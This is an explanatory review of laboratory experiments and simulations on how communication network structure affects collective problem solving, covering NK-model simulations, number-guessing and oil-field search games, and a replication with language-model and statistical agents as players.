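# Laboratory experiments on network structure and collective problem solving by human groups

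## What do these experiments test?

These experiments test how a group's communication network, the pattern of who can see whose work, affects how well the group solves a problem. Researchers place people in groups with different networks, give every group the same problem, and compare the results. In one group everyone may see everyone else's attempts, while in another each person sees only those of a few others. The groups are otherwise alike in their people and pay, so a difference in results is evidence about the network's effect.

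Lazer and Friedman's *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, a working paper that became a 2007 article in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, reported a computer simulation in which groups that spread news quickly did better at first but worse in the end, at least on hard problems. This gave a reason to doubt that more communication helps. Most people would expect it to, because a good idea that spreads quickly doesn't have to be found again. Kevin Zollman's models of scientists choosing between theories gave a similar result. *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* (2017) counts them among the earliest and most influential models of this kind.

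The experiments test whether groups of people behave as the simulated groups did. The results matter outside the laboratory because simulations like these are a main support for the idea that a research community, such as AI alignment, might do better if its members heard less from one another.

### How an experiment runs

In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran a contest for people trained in statistics, with the usual features of these experiments. The task was to choose, from a list of 11 or 14 variables, the ones that best predict some quantity, such as a company's weekly sales. Each variable is either included or left out, so the longer list allows 2^14 = 16,384 possible solutions. In the typical trial, twenty people arrived on a website, and the experimenters split them at random into two groups of ten with different networks. Each person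 kept one randomly assigned position in the network throughout. Both groups started with the same set of solutions.

Participants then played fifteen one-minute rounds. In each round, a participant could add or remove one variable, or replace her whole model with that of somebody she could see. She then learned her new score. At the end she received up to $10, depending on the quality of her final solution. Nobody could see the shape of the network or the size of the group.

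Researchers call trying new solutions exploration, and using or refining solutions that somebody already has exploitation. Copying a better solution guarantees an improvement, but it uses up a round that the person could have spent looking for an even better one. Other experimenters have used quite different puzzles, or let people share facts as well as finished solutions, but they too assign the network and compare what the groups achieve.

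Researchers run these experiments in a laboratory so that they can assign people's contacts at random. Outside the laboratory, people choose their contacts, often because they are alike, and each person's results depend on the results of the others. A research team with many outside ties may do well because of those ties, or it may have them because able people like to work with a successful team. Chandrasekhar and Jackson (2025), in *Experimenting with Networks*, argue that it can be hopeless to tell which is true without some controlled or random variation.

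In the field study *Network Structure, Efficiency, and Performance in WikiProjects*, Platt and Romero (2018) used quality ratings to compare 2,279 WikiProjects, which are groups of Wikipedia editors who look after articles on a common theme. Projects whose editors had few collaborators on average tended to produce better articles with less work. This doesn't establish that having fewer ties improved performance, because no experimenter assigned the editors to their collaborators. A contentious subject, for example, might attract many editors and yield poor articles for reasons unrelated to the network.

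Chandrasekhar and Jackson list small and artificial networks, low stakes, and an isolated setting as limitations of laboratory experiments. Playing for fifteen minutes to earn at most $10 is very different from a research career, in which a person may risk years on an idea that nobody else is trying.

People in the same group influence one another, so their results are not independent, and the group has to be the unit of analysis. Brackbill and Centola recruited 180 participants, who formed eight pairs of groups. If network structure made no difference, the same kind of network would still win all eight pairs 0.8% of the time, and at least seven of the eight 7% of the time. Counting only wins, a single loss is therefore enough to turn strong evidence into weak evidence in an experiment of this size. Chandrasekhar and Jackson write that laboratory experiments have very little trouble with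 statistical power. That seems too optimistic for this literature, where each extra observation requires another ten or twenty people.

### Describing a network

A network consists of people and the ties between them. A tie means that two people can see each other's work. A person's degree is their number of ties, and a network's density is the share of all possible ties that exist. In a complete network, everyone can see everyone else's work, so the density is 1. "Well-connected" and "sparse" loosely mean having more and fewer ties.

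Most of the theory depends on the mean path length, which is the number of steps along ties in the shortest route between two members, averaged over all pairs. If people pass news on one step per round, this is how many rounds it takes, on average, to get from one member to another. In a complete network, where everyone is tied to everyone else, the mean path length is 1.

The usual comparison is a ring, where people sit in a circle and everyone sees the two nearest people on each side. In a ring of ten, each person has four contacts one step away. Four more people are two steps away, because one of those contacts can see them, and the person directly opposite is three steps away. The average distance from one person to the other nine is therefore (4 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 1 × 3)/9 = 15/9 ≈ 1.67. This is also the average for the whole network, because the distances are the same for everyone.

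In a ring of twenty people, still with four contacts each, the distances from one person to the other 19 run up to five steps and add up to 55, so the average distance is 55/19 = 2.89 steps. Brackbill and Centola report both averages for their two sizes of ring. Going from ten to twenty people lengthens the paths without changing anyone's number of contacts.

Clustering is the degree to which a person's contacts are also contacts of one another. On the ring, a person's four contacts could have six ties among themselves and in fact have three, so clustering is 0.5. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2014), an experiment with groups of sixteen, used an extreme case called the "caveman" network, which has four small groups of four people who see one another's work. An experimenter can change clustering without changing degree by swapping a tie inside a small group for one that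 leads out of it.

| Network | Degree | Density | Mean path length | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, ten people | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring, ten people, four contacts each | 4 | 0.44 | 1.67 | 0.5 |
| Ring, twenty people, four contacts each | 4 | 0.21 | 2.89 | 0.5 |
| Line, ten people | 1.8 on average | 0.2 | 3.67 | 0 |

A short-path network has a low mean path length, and a long-path network has a high one. Much of the literature calls them "efficient" and "inefficient", which is unfortunate because the words seem to imply that short-path networks work better. They refer only to how fast information can travel. Platt and Romero add to the confusion by using "efficiency" to mean a group's improvement per unit of work.

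As the table shows, replacing a ring with a complete network changes all of these quantities at once. Brackbill and Centola acknowledge that their two networks also differ in degree and density, but they single out path length because theoretical work has found that it matters most for this type of problem. That choice is reasonable, but it relies on the theory being tested. If groups in the ring do better, the reason may be the long paths, or just that each person has fewer people to copy.

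Degree and path length can vary separately in real networks. In Platt and Romero's Wikipedia data, low degree and short paths were both associated with better articles. Whether "less connected" projects did better therefore depends on whether connectedness is measured by degree or by path length.

### The simulation behind the prediction

Lazer and Friedman simulated problem solving with the NK model, which Stuart Kauffman developed to study evolution. The model generates artificial problems whose difficulty the researcher can set. A solution is a string of N digits, each 0 or 1. The digits could represent yes-or-no decisions about the design of an engine, or which variables to include in a statistical model.

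Every digit contributes something to the score. How much it contributes depends on its own value and on the values of K other digits. For each digit, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every combination of those K + 1 values, and there are 2^(K+1) combinations. The score of the whole string is the average of the N contributions:

score(s) = (1/N) × [c₁(s) + c₂(s) + … + c_N(s)]

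where c_i(s) is the number drawn for digit i, given its own value and the values of its K partners in the string s.

The solution landscape maps every possible solution to its score, with better solutions higher up. If K is 0, each digit has a best value that doesn't depend on the others. The landscape then has one peak, and a searcher who changes one digit at a time and keeps every improvement will reach it from any starting point. When K is larger, changing one digit also alters what other digits contribute, so a change that raises the score in one string can lower it in another. The landscape becomes rugged, meaning it has many separate peaks. A local peak is a solution that no small change improves, though a better one exists elsewhere. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, compare the search to climbing a hill while seeing only the ground nearby. At the top of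 a small hill, every visible step leads down, so the climber stays there.

In the 2007 article, N is 20 and K is 5. That makes 1,048,576 possible solutions, whose scores all derive from 20 × 64 = 1,280 random numbers. The model divides each score by the highest on the landscape and raises the result to the eighth power, which leaves most solutions with low scores and makes a few stand out. A solution 90% as good as the best, for example, ends up with a score of only 0.43. Because of this rescaling, the size of a gap between two networks in the simulation means less than which network scores higher.

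One hundred simulated agents search the landscape, each starting from a random string. In every round, each agent compares its score with those of its network neighbours. If the best neighbour has a higher score, the agent copies that neighbour's whole string. Otherwise it changes one randomly chosen digit of its own string and keeps the change only if the score rises.

The agents follow this rule in different networks. These range from the complete network to a line, in which each agent sees only the agents just before and after it. In a line of 100 agents, the mean path length is about 34. The networks between these extremes are random networks of varying density and "small-world" networks, where most ties are local and a few shortcuts connect distant parts.

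Lazer and Friedman (2007) found that on a complex problem, networks that spread information faster gave better results in the short run but worse results in the long run. Speeding up the flow of information over a given network had the same effect. At intermediate times, moderately connected networks did better than both the complete network and the poorly connected one.

Copying raises an agent's score, but it also replaces the agent's previous string, so the agent loses whatever that string might have led to. In the complete network, the best early solution reaches everyone after one round. All one hundred agents then search around the same string, and the search ends when they reach its peak, even if there are higher peaks elsewhere. This is premature convergence, in which a group settles on one solution before it has found a better one. In the line, the same solution takes dozens of rounds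 to spread. Agents it has not yet reached keep climbing other peaks, some of which are higher.

The result does not depend on the details of the NK model. Akçakır and colleagues built a different landscape, a surface with many peaks over a flat grid, and put sixteen agents on it. They began with a line network and added ties at random until the network was complete. When agents used their ties only to copy one another, the group's average score fell as density rose. The prediction does depend on how agents use their ties, however. The ranking of the networks reversed when agents used their contacts to find new moves, and other simulations have reversed it by changing whom the agents copy.

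People can ignore a contact's better solution, copy part of it, or change several things at once and accept a worse result for a round. Brackbill and Centola left little room for this. Their platform allowed one change per round, offered copying only when a contact had a better solution, and undid any change that made a participant's solution worse. Such an experiment tests whether the network has the predicted effect when people search much as the simulated agents do. An experiment that gives people more freedom also tests whether they search that way. If it doesn't find the predicted effect, the theory could be wrong about how people search or about the network's effect.

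### An example with three digits

A landscape small enough to check by hand shows the trap. Let a solution have three digits, and let the scores be as follows:

| Solution | Score |
|---|---|
| 000 | 6 |
| 001, 010, 100 | 3 |
| 011 | 4 |
| 101, 110 | 5 |
| 111 | 10 |

The problem has two peaks. The best solution is 111, which scores 10. The other peak, 000, scores 6 and is only a local peak, because changing any one of its digits lowers the score to 3.

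A person who holds 011, with a score of 4, will copy a neighbour who holds 000, which scores 6. She is then stuck, because every change she can make leads to a 3, and she will stay at 6 unless somebody in view finds 111. If she had seen nobody, she would have changed one of her three digits at random in each round. Two of the changes give a score of 3, so she would have rejected them, and the third gives 111. Her chance of finding the best solution would therefore have been 1/3 in each round, or 1 − (2/3)^5 = 87% over five rounds. Copying gained her two points at once but lost her another six that she would probably have gained soon after.

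If one person in a complete network of ten holds 000 and the other nine hold 011, all nine copy 000 in the first round, and the group never scores more than 6.

On the ring with four contacts each, only four people copy in the first round. The four people two steps away have not yet seen the 6, so each has one try of her own, and the person three steps away has two. That makes six tries, each with a 1/3 chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (2/3)^6, or 91%. Once somebody has found 111, it spreads to everyone, since it scores 10 and the other solution scores 6. The number of tries follows from the path lengths. The distances to the other nine people add up to 15, and every step beyond the first gives somebody one more round of independent search, which makes 15 − 9 = 6 tries.

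This example favors the ring by design, since nine people begin one change away from the best solution. A different start can favor the complete network. If one of the ten had held 111 from the beginning, everyone in the complete network would have had a 10 after one round, while the ring would have needed three. Long paths delay the spread of good solutions as much as misleading ones. They help when the first attractive solution is likely to be a local peak and the people who have not heard of it have a fair chance of finding something better.

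### What counts as doing better

Experimenters report several outcomes, and a network can be ahead on one and behind on another. The simplest is speed, the number of rounds a group needs to reach a given score. Lazer and Friedman predict that networks with short paths will score higher early but reach worse final solutions, so the result may depend on when the experiment ends. If a complete network is ahead after ten rounds but groups with longer paths are still improving, the prediction has not failed. It would be evidence against the prediction if the complete network were still ahead after every group had stopped improving.

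Final quality can mean the average score of all members or the best solution that any member found. In the three-digit landscape, connecting people can improve the first and worsen the second. If ten people start from random solutions and work alone, each has a 75% chance of ending at 111 and otherwise ends at 000, for an average score of 9. At least one of them almost certainly finds 111, because the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a million. If the same ten people are connected in a complete network, the group's best early solution determines where everyone ends. In about 21% of cases, somebody starts at 000 and nobody at 111, and everyone finishes with a 6. In practically all other cases, everyone finishes with a 10. The average rises to about 9.2, but the chance that anyone finds the best solution falls from near certainty to 79%.

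Akçakır and colleagues found the same pattern on their much larger landscape. Copying raised the group's average but lowered the best solution found, compared with agents who had no contact. This comparison matters because many experiments compare networks only with each other, not with isolated people. If people use their ties only to copy, and only the best solution matters, the model implies that having no ties is better than being connected in a ring.

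Which outcome matters depends on the group's purpose. A team of engineers who will build a single design needs only one member to find a good one. A sales force needs a good average, because its members' results add up. Akçakır and colleagues give the example of a beehive, which gains little if one bee finds a rich meadow and the rest return with nothing. Science is like the engineering team in some respects, since everyone can use one person's proof or vaccine, provided that others eventually hear of it and recognise its value.

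Raw scores are hard to compare across problems, so experimenters often rescale them. Brackbill and Centola set the average of the group's starting solutions at 0 and the best possible solution at 1. A group that starts at an average of 40 points on a problem where 100 is the maximum, and whose best member reaches 85, scores (85 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 0.75. The experimenter must know the best possible solution to use this scale. When the possible solutions are 16,384 regression models, a computer can try them all. This requirement is one reason experimenters choose such problems. They differ in this respect from research problems, where nobody knows how far the best known answer falls short of the best possible one.

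The remaining outcome, diversity, is the number of different solutions that a group's members hold at a given time. Shore and colleagues, whose participants had to work out the details of a fictional terrorist plot from scattered clues, counted the unique theories that each group put forward. Participants in these experiments are not paid for diversity, but it matters because long paths are supposed to help groups by keeping more solutions in use for longer. If a long-path group won without having been more diverse along the way, the result would confirm the prediction but contradict the explanation for it. Diversity also doesn't help a group whose members hold on to different poor solutions and never adopt the good one that somebody has found.

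## What did the first experiments on searching and copying find?

The first experiments found that the best network depends on how hard the best answer is to find. *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008) bases this conclusion on three experiments in which people guessed numbers and saw one another's scores. Complete networks did well when the scores had a single broad peak, while rings of mostly local ties did best when the highest scores lay on a narrow spike. The evidence for problems between these extremes is weaker than later summaries suggest.

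Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2005) reported results for two kinds of problem at a conference, in *Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups*, two years before Lazer and Friedman's article appeared. They predicted that a small-world network would do best on problems with several peaks, because people in different parts of it could search separately and its few shortcuts would then spread what they found.

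### Guessing numbers

Students at Indiana University sat at computers in one room, and in each round every student had 20 seconds to guess a number between 0 and 100. A hidden function turned the guess into a score between 0 and 50. Each student then saw their own score and the guesses and scores of their neighbours in the network. After fifteen rounds, the group started again with a new function and a new network.

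The experimenters instructed students to collect as many points as possible over all the rounds, so a student who tried an unknown number gave up the points they could have had by repeating a good guess. The students took part for course credit.

The computer also added random noise to every score, with a standard deviation of 5 points, which made it harder to tell a good peak from a slightly better one. Suppose the best peak is worth 50 points and a lesser one 45. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points, so someone who saw one guess at each peak would think the lesser one was better about 24% of the time. Averaging three guesses at each peak would reduce this to 11%. Having many neighbours therefore has a benefit here that it doesn't have in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, where agents see exact scores.

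Groups had between 5 and 18 members, with a median of 12. The 2005 paper reports 112 groups and 1,358 participants, but these totals probably count each play of the game as a separate group, and so count some people more than once. Each group played several series, and the paper's statistical tests use 111 observations, 54 for one function and 57 for the other.

### The four networks

The four networks were a complete network, a ring lattice, a small-world network and a random network. The ring lattice was a circle in which each person saw the people on either side, and 30% of the members received an extra tie to somebody two places away. The small-world network used the same circle, but its extra ties led to random people at least three places away. The random network had the same number of ties as these two, but they were placed at random, provided that everyone could be reached. A group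 of twelve would have about 16 ties in each of these three networks and 66 in the complete one.

Mason and colleagues measured the networks they used and, for each round, the share of people whose guess was within one standard deviation of the top of the best peak. The last two columns give this share, averaged over all fifteen rounds.

| Network | Neighbours per person, group of twelve | Mean path length | Clustering | Near the best answer, one peak | Near the best answer, three peaks |
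|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 82% | 53% |
| Small-world | 2.6 | 2.61 | 0.09 | 80% | 67% |
| Random | 2.6 | 2.57 | 0.37 | 77% | 40% |
| Ring lattice | 2.6 | 3.08 | 0.35 | 66% | 43% |

### Two equally good answers

In one of the three experiments in their 2008 article, Mason and colleagues tested whether a group would settle on a single answer when another was just as good. They found that members tended to converge on similar solutions. If twelve people each chose between two equally good answers by tossing a coin, all twelve would choose the same one in only about 1 in 2,000 groups.

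Convergence does no harm in this case, since both peaks earn the same score. But it shows that people copy enough to bring a group together even when neither peak scores higher, as the theory of premature convergence assumes. The copying is also reasonable, because a student who has found neither peak gains at once by moving to whichever one her neighbour has found.

### One peak

When the problem has a single broad peak, copying a better guess can't mislead anyone. Groups in the ring lattice did significantly worse than groups in the other three networks (p = 0.01). Almost 80% of people in those three networks were near the peak by the third round, while people in the lattice didn't reach that level until the ninth.

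The number of rounds before the first person reached the peak did not differ between the networks. The lattice groups did worse because the answer then spread more slowly, through a longer chain of people. Long-range ties helped by shortening that chain, and a few were enough, as the small-world network did nearly as well as the complete one with about a quarter of the ties. In the 2005 data, the complete network's lead over the small-world and random networks was small and not statistically significant, although later summaries often say it did best on this function.

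The lattice groups also kept their guesses more spread out, as the theory predicts for long paths. Mason and colleagues report this difference as highly significant (p < 0.001), but their test seems to treat each round as independent, since it has 795 observations, the number that 53 plays of fifteen rounds would give. A group's guesses in one round depend heavily on its guesses in the round before, so the difference may well be real but is less certain than the test suggests.

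### Three peaks

The harder function had one best peak and two that were almost as high. The small-world groups did best on this function. On average, their first member reached the best peak after 3.47 rounds, compared with 5.10 in the complete network (p < 0.05). They also had the largest share of people near that peak across all rounds (p < 0.005).

Mason and colleagues explain that people in the complete network adopted the first good solution they found, which was the best one only a third of the time. Otherwise, the group had to wait for an adventurous or bored member to try something else. In the small-world network, one part of the group could settle on a worse solution without everyone else adopting it, and once another part found the best solution, information about it spread through the network's shortcuts.

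This account is plausible, but the table gives reasons to doubt it. The random networks had the same number of ties as the small-world networks and almost the same mean path length, but much more clustering. If local cliques keep a group from settling too early, the random groups should have been well protected, yet they did worst of all. The small-world networks had hardly any cliques, because the researchers built them by adding long ties to a circle in which most people's neighbours were not tied to each other. Something else about the random networks may have hurt performance, such as a few people with many ties whom everyone copied. The difference may also be partly due to chance.

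The small-world groups' lead over the complete network was also partly a matter of speed. Goldstone, Roberts and Gureckis, in *Emergent Processes in Group Behavior*, describe the lead as strongest in the first half of the rounds. In Lazer and Friedman's simulation, the complete network was ahead early and behind later. The results don't strictly conflict, because the simulation measured average scores and a group on a lesser peak still scores well, but the experiment doesn't clearly confirm the simulation either.

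### A needle beside a hill

The hardest function had a broad hill worth 50 points and, elsewhere, a very thin peak worth 70. Almost anyone can find the hill, but nothing on it shows where the thin peak is. The ring lattice, which had done worst on the easy function, did best on this one.

Slow news of the hill is useful in this problem because it keeps some people searching. If the needle covers 3 of the 101 possible guesses, twelve people guessing at random have a 30% chance per round that at least one of them hits it. If all twelve move to the hill after the first round, the group's chance stays at about 30%. If six of them keep guessing at random for another five rounds, their thirty extra guesses have a 60% chance of hitting the needle, and the chance for the whole game rises to about 72%.

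In *Complex exploration dynamics from simple heuristics in a collective learning environment*, Sloman, Goldstone and Gonzalez (2019) reanalysed the original data and found the pattern this explanation requires. They measured how widely each person's guesses covered the range of numbers. They compared every pair of guesses instead of using the variance, because the variance would be high even for somebody who only alternated between 0 and 100. On the needle function, people in complete networks explored less than the average over all conditions, and people in the lattice explored more.

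The reanalysis also suggests how this happens. People moved less after a high or improved score and more after a low one, a rule that psychologists call "win-stay, lose-shift". Whether a score counts as a win depends on the scores a person has seen. If nobody has found the needle, 50 points looks like the maximum, and the group behaves much as it does on the one-peak function, where stopping at 50 is correct. Sloman and colleagues suggest that people in the lattice take longer to find a score that satisfies them. In the lattice and on the needle function, wide exploration also tended to come before higher scores. That evidence is correlational, since nobody assigned people to explore.

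The lattice improved a group's chances of finding the needle, but only a small share of participants found it in any network.

### How far the results can be trusted

Goldstone, Wisdom and colleagues (2013), in *Learning along with others*, summarise the experiments as showing that the harder the problem, the more groups benefit from networks that keep local neighbourhoods intact. This pattern rests on only three functions, and the result for the one of middle difficulty is doubtful. The results for the easiest and hardest functions are more convincing, because they differ in the expected direction and there is a clear reason for each.

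The small number of groups is a large part of the problem. After leaving out incomplete data, Sloman and colleagues had only 9 plays of the three-peak function in complete networks and 12 in small-world networks. For the needle, they pooled two experiments and had 28 plays in complete networks and 28 in the lattice, which is another reason to put more weight on that result. Plays by the same people are not fully independent, so the effective sample sizes are smaller than these counts.

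Another weakness of the 2005 design is that the best number was different in each of its eight series, one for each combination of four networks and two functions. A network's result on a function may therefore depend partly on which number was best. If the best number in the small-world series was one that people like to guess early, those groups would have done well in any network.

The reanalysis used no new participants, so it can't show whether the results would appear again. Sloman, Goldstone and Gonzalez's computer model of the task, in *A Social Interpolation model of group problem-solving*, can't show this either, and they say explicitly that it is not a replication. Their simulated players estimate the score of an untried number from the scores of nearby ones and are more likely to choose numbers with high estimates. In groups of fifteen, the complete network did best on one peak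 and worst on the needle, but no network clearly won on three peaks. The model therefore reproduces the results that were already more believable.

The needle result also depended on what the simulated players expected from untried numbers. When they expected high scores, complete networks did as well as the lattice, because players kept exploring whatever their neighbours had found. Sloman and colleagues conclude that a team leader might do better to make untried options more attractive than to restrict communication. The suggestion is sensible because cutting ties also slows the spread of good answers, but it comes from a simulation and would need to be tested with people.

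The task is also very small compared with most real problems. A group of twelve makes 180 guesses in fifteen rounds, and there are only 101 numbers. If the members could talk, they could divide up the numbers and try them all in nine rounds. They fail to find the needle because they can't coordinate and because each wants points now. In a problem with millions of possible solutions, no group could try them all, and the balance between searching separately and building on what others have found might be quite different.

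Finally, the complete network and the lattice differ in degree as well as path length, as Brackbill and Centola's two networks do. In a group of twelve, each person has 11 neighbours in the complete network and two or three in the lattice, so people in the lattice may have explored more just because they saw so few scores each round. Mason later ran a larger experiment with Duncan Watts in which everyone had the same number of neighbours, and groups with shorter path lengths tended to do better even on landscapes with many peaks.

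## Why did better-connected groups win the oil-field game?

Better-connected groups probably won because their members learned of good locations sooner, in a game where every round counted toward players' earnings. These groups had shorter paths between members, not more ties, since everyone in every network had exactly three contacts. Mason and Watts (2012) reported the groups' advantage in *Collaborative learning in networks*, based on 256 web games played by groups of sixteen. The result went against Lazer and Friedman's simulation, in which long paths help on hard problems, and against the pattern in the number-guessing game.

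Everyone in the oil-field game had three contacts, so the number of contacts can't have caused the difference between networks, as it could have in the number-guessing experiments.

### The game and its networks

Groups of sixteen players searched a map of a desert for hidden oil fields. In each of fifteen rounds, all the players chose a location at the same time, and each learned how many points her location was worth. From the second round on, each player also saw every location her three contacts had tried and what they had earned there. In the abstract of a talk that seems to describe the same experiment, Mason (2011) adds that players could copy a contact's choice exactly and get the same reward, and that they did not know they were in a network of a particular shape.

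Players earned money in proportion to the points they collected over all fifteen rounds, so a round spent on a poor location reduced a player's pay even if the group learned something from it.

Each of the eight networks had 24 ties, a density of 0.2, and they differed only in how the ties were arranged. Their mean path lengths ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 steps. A mean of 2.20 is the shortest possible when everyone has three contacts. Each contact has two other ties, so of the other 15 people, three are one step away, at most six are two steps away, and the remaining six are at least three steps away. The shortest mean is therefore (3 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 6 × 3)/15 = 2.20. A network can reach this minimum only if no two of a person's contacts are tied to each other, so its clustering is zero.

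Clustering also tends to rise with path length across the other networks. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, reanalysed the human data and note that several other measures, including clustering, rank the eight networks similarly. The experiment therefore separates path length from degree but not from clustering. In a clustered network, a person's contacts have mostly seen the same things, so she learns less from them. This could hurt a group as much as long paths do.

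The range of path lengths is also narrow. If news travels one step per round, it reaches the average member of the longest-path network only 1.67 rounds later than the average member of the shortest-path one. In Lazer and Friedman's line of 100 agents, news can take dozens of rounds to reach an agent. The oil-field game therefore tests their prediction over a small part of the range it was meant to cover.

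### A map with many hills

Mason and Watts generated their maps with Perlin noise, a computer graphics technique for drawing natural-looking terrain. It adds together several layers of smoothed random numbers. The coarse layers produce broad hills and valleys, and the fine layers add bumps. The landscape was rugged, with a single highest peak, so a group could easily settle on a location that was good but not the best. Mason and Watts chose this kind of problem because earlier work suggested it would favour long-path networks, where information spreads slowly and so some players keep searching.

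The map was too big for a group to search completely. The version that He and colleagues built has 101 × 101 = 10,201 locations, and sixteen people make 240 guesses in fifteen rounds, enough to try about 2% of the locations. In the number-guessing game, by contrast, a group of twelve had more guesses than there were numbers.

But the oil-field map is easier than its size suggests, because nearby locations have similar values. On He and colleagues' maps, where the best location is worth 100 points, players who guessed at random found a location worth at least 99 in 11% of games (54 of 480). Computer players that used the values they had seen to predict the rest found one in 91 to 99% of games. Such predictions would be useless for finding the thin peak in the number-guessing game, because the values around it don't reveal it. This may be why long paths helped with the thin peak but not with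 the oil fields.

### What the groups earned

People who could see one another's results did better on average than people who searched alone. Mason and Watts had expected this, since group members can copy a good location that one of them finds. But as the three-digit example showed, copying can raise a group's average while lowering the chance that anyone finds the best solution.

Groups in short-path networks also earned more than groups in long-path networks. He and colleagues report the size of this difference for 232 of the games, from 29 sessions. In each session, sixteen people played one game on each of the eight networks, with a different map every time. The average player earned 4.65 fewer points per round for each extra step of mean path length. The shortest-path and longest-path networks differ by 1.67 steps, which amounts to about 7.8 points per round (4.65 × 1.67), or about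 116 points per player over the whole game.

### Counting games or counting networks

The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as one observation. When He and colleagues treated each of the 232 games as an observation, as Mason and Watts had, they found a standard error of 1.79 and p = 0.010. They then averaged the 29 games on each network and fitted a line through the eight averages. The slope was the same, but the standard error rose to 2.21 and p rose to 0.082, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

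The number of networks matters because path length varies only between networks. Suppose a researcher tests whether tall teachers get better exam results by collecting the marks of 29 pupils from each of eight teachers. She has data on 232 pupils but only eight teachers. If the tallest teacher happens to be very good, all 29 of his pupils will do well, and they will look like 29 separate pieces of evidence that height helps. Similarly, one of the long-path networks may have some other feature that hurts every group in it. Another thousand games on the same eight networks would make the comparison between those eight more precise, but would provide little evidence about whether a ninth network would fit the pattern.

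Most of the change in the p-value comes from having only eight networks. With the same standard error of 2.21 but hundreds of independent observations, p would be about 0.04. It is 0.082 because eight points give only a rough estimate of how far networks typically fall from the line. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −8.2 to −1.1 when each game counts as one observation, and from about −10.1 to +0.8 when each network does.

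The second interval is the right one for a general claim about path length, and it includes zero. Any benefit from long paths within it is small. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against Lazer and Friedman's prediction that long paths help, at least for this task, than for a general advantage of short paths.

The games are not fully independent, because the same people played in many of them. This experiment and two unrelated ones together ran 571 web games with only 466 different people. This repetition does not obviously favour any one network, since each session included all eight networks. A particularly able group of sixteen would have raised every network's average by about the same amount.

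The games He and colleagues ran with computer players show how a different design could have given a clearer answer. For one type of player, the standard error fell from 0.45 to 0.20 when they used averages over twenty maps instead of single games. They attribute the improvement to the averaging, but averaging alone would not usually have this effect. The more likely reason is that they used the same maps for every network, so an unusually hard map lowered all the averages equally. In the human experiment, each network had its own maps, so some of the difference between networks may be due to which maps they happened to get.

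### Who pays for exploring?

Mason describes a social dilemma in which a player does better by going to locations somebody has already found, but the group does better if its members explore.

Suppose a player knows a location that yields 70 points per round, and an unfamiliar one yields 40 on average. She then gives up about 30 points by exploring. If she finds a location that yields 100, she gains an extra 30 points in each of, say, ten remaining rounds, or 300 in total. Exploring therefore benefits her on average only if her chance of success is above 30/300 = 10%. But if the other fifteen players copy her and each use the better location for eight rounds, the group gains 300 + 15 × 8 × 30 = 3,900 points, so exploring benefits the group at any chance above about 0.8%. If the chance is between 0.8% and 10%, a selfish player will stay where she is, although the group would benefit if she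 explored.

Long paths don't solve this problem. Some players take longer to learn about the good location, so they have less to lose by exploring, but the same delay reduces the benefit to everyone else when somebody succeeds. Paying people for what others learn from them would address the problem more directly, although Mason and Watts did not test this.

A player's position can matter too, even when everyone has three contacts, because some positions are closer to the rest of the group than others. Mason found that groups did best in decentralised networks, where no position stands out. In a hierarchical network, players in central positions did better than others in their group, but even the best-placed player did only about as well as the average player in a decentralised network.

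### Did people search differently from the simulated agents?

Mason and Watts attribute their result to how individuals chose between exploring and exploiting. They found that these choices depended on network structure, strategic considerations, and how much the best peak was worth compared with the others. Lazer and Friedman's agents, by contrast, follow the same rule everywhere.

He and colleagues summarise the explanation a little differently, saying that people copied only partly and inexactly, which kept enough variety in the group for fast communication to help. Their reanalysis fits this. People copied on 54% of turns, counting a guess as copying if it fell within 3 units of a location that one of the player's contacts had chosen in the previous round. The average distance between two members' guesses fell from 43 units in the first round to 10 in the last, so the groups converged,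 but not on a single location.

These findings show that people did not behave like the simulated agents, but they don't show that this difference is why short paths won. Two later simulations make it plausible that the way people use their contacts could reverse the result. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that short-path networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts, and long-path networks did better when agents copied the most successful contact. The first rule probably doesn't describe the oil-field players, though, because on a map with thousands of locations, three contacts will rarely have chosen the same one until the group has already begun to converge.

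The other possibility is that players used their contacts' results to decide where to explore. They could avoid areas where a contact had done poorly, and suspect a hill where two good results were close together. Lazer and Friedman's agents, by contrast, learn nothing from a neighbour with a lower score. When Akçakır and colleagues let agents search together before they began to copy, a single round of collaboration was enough for the complete network to beat the line on both the group's average and its best solution. Shared exploration seems the more promising explanation, because oil-field players could see their contacts' full histories, including failures.

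The task itself is also open to objection, because players can reach any point on the map in one move and so are never really stuck on a local peak.

### The same game with artificial players

He and colleagues repeated the game with artificial players in the same eight networks, which allows a test of the explanation. If short paths help only because people vary their strategy or copy inexactly, the advantage should disappear among players that apply one formula everywhere and copy a lot.

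Two of their four types of player were statistical programs. Each program estimates the value of every location on the map from the results that it and its contacts have had, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. One of them, known as UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), then picks the location x with the highest value of

μ(x) + κ × σ(x)

where μ(x) is the estimated value, σ(x) is the uncertainty, and κ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. A large κ sends the program to places it knows little about. The other program, EI (for "expected improvement"), picks the location that it expects to improve most on the best result so far.

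The other two types were copies of gpt-oss-120b, a language model from OpenAI that anyone can download and run. Each copy received a description of the game and the results that it and its three contacts had so far, and replied with a location. In the second version, the researchers added one sentence to the first-round instructions, telling the model to choose its location at random.

Each type of player played 480 games on 60 maps. The maps were new because the originals are not publicly available, so the sizes of the effects for human and artificial players cannot be compared, although their directions can.

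| Players | Turns spent copying | Average distance between guesses in the last round | Change in points per extra step | p, counting games | p, counting averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 10 | −4.65 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| Language model | 77% | 2–3 | −0.41 | 0.619 | 0.260 |
| Language model, random first guess | 86% | 2–3 | −1.37 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| UCB program | 74% | 2–3 | −0.99 | 0.026 | below 0.001 |
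| EI program | 75% | 2–3 | −1.26 | 0.005 | below 0.001 |

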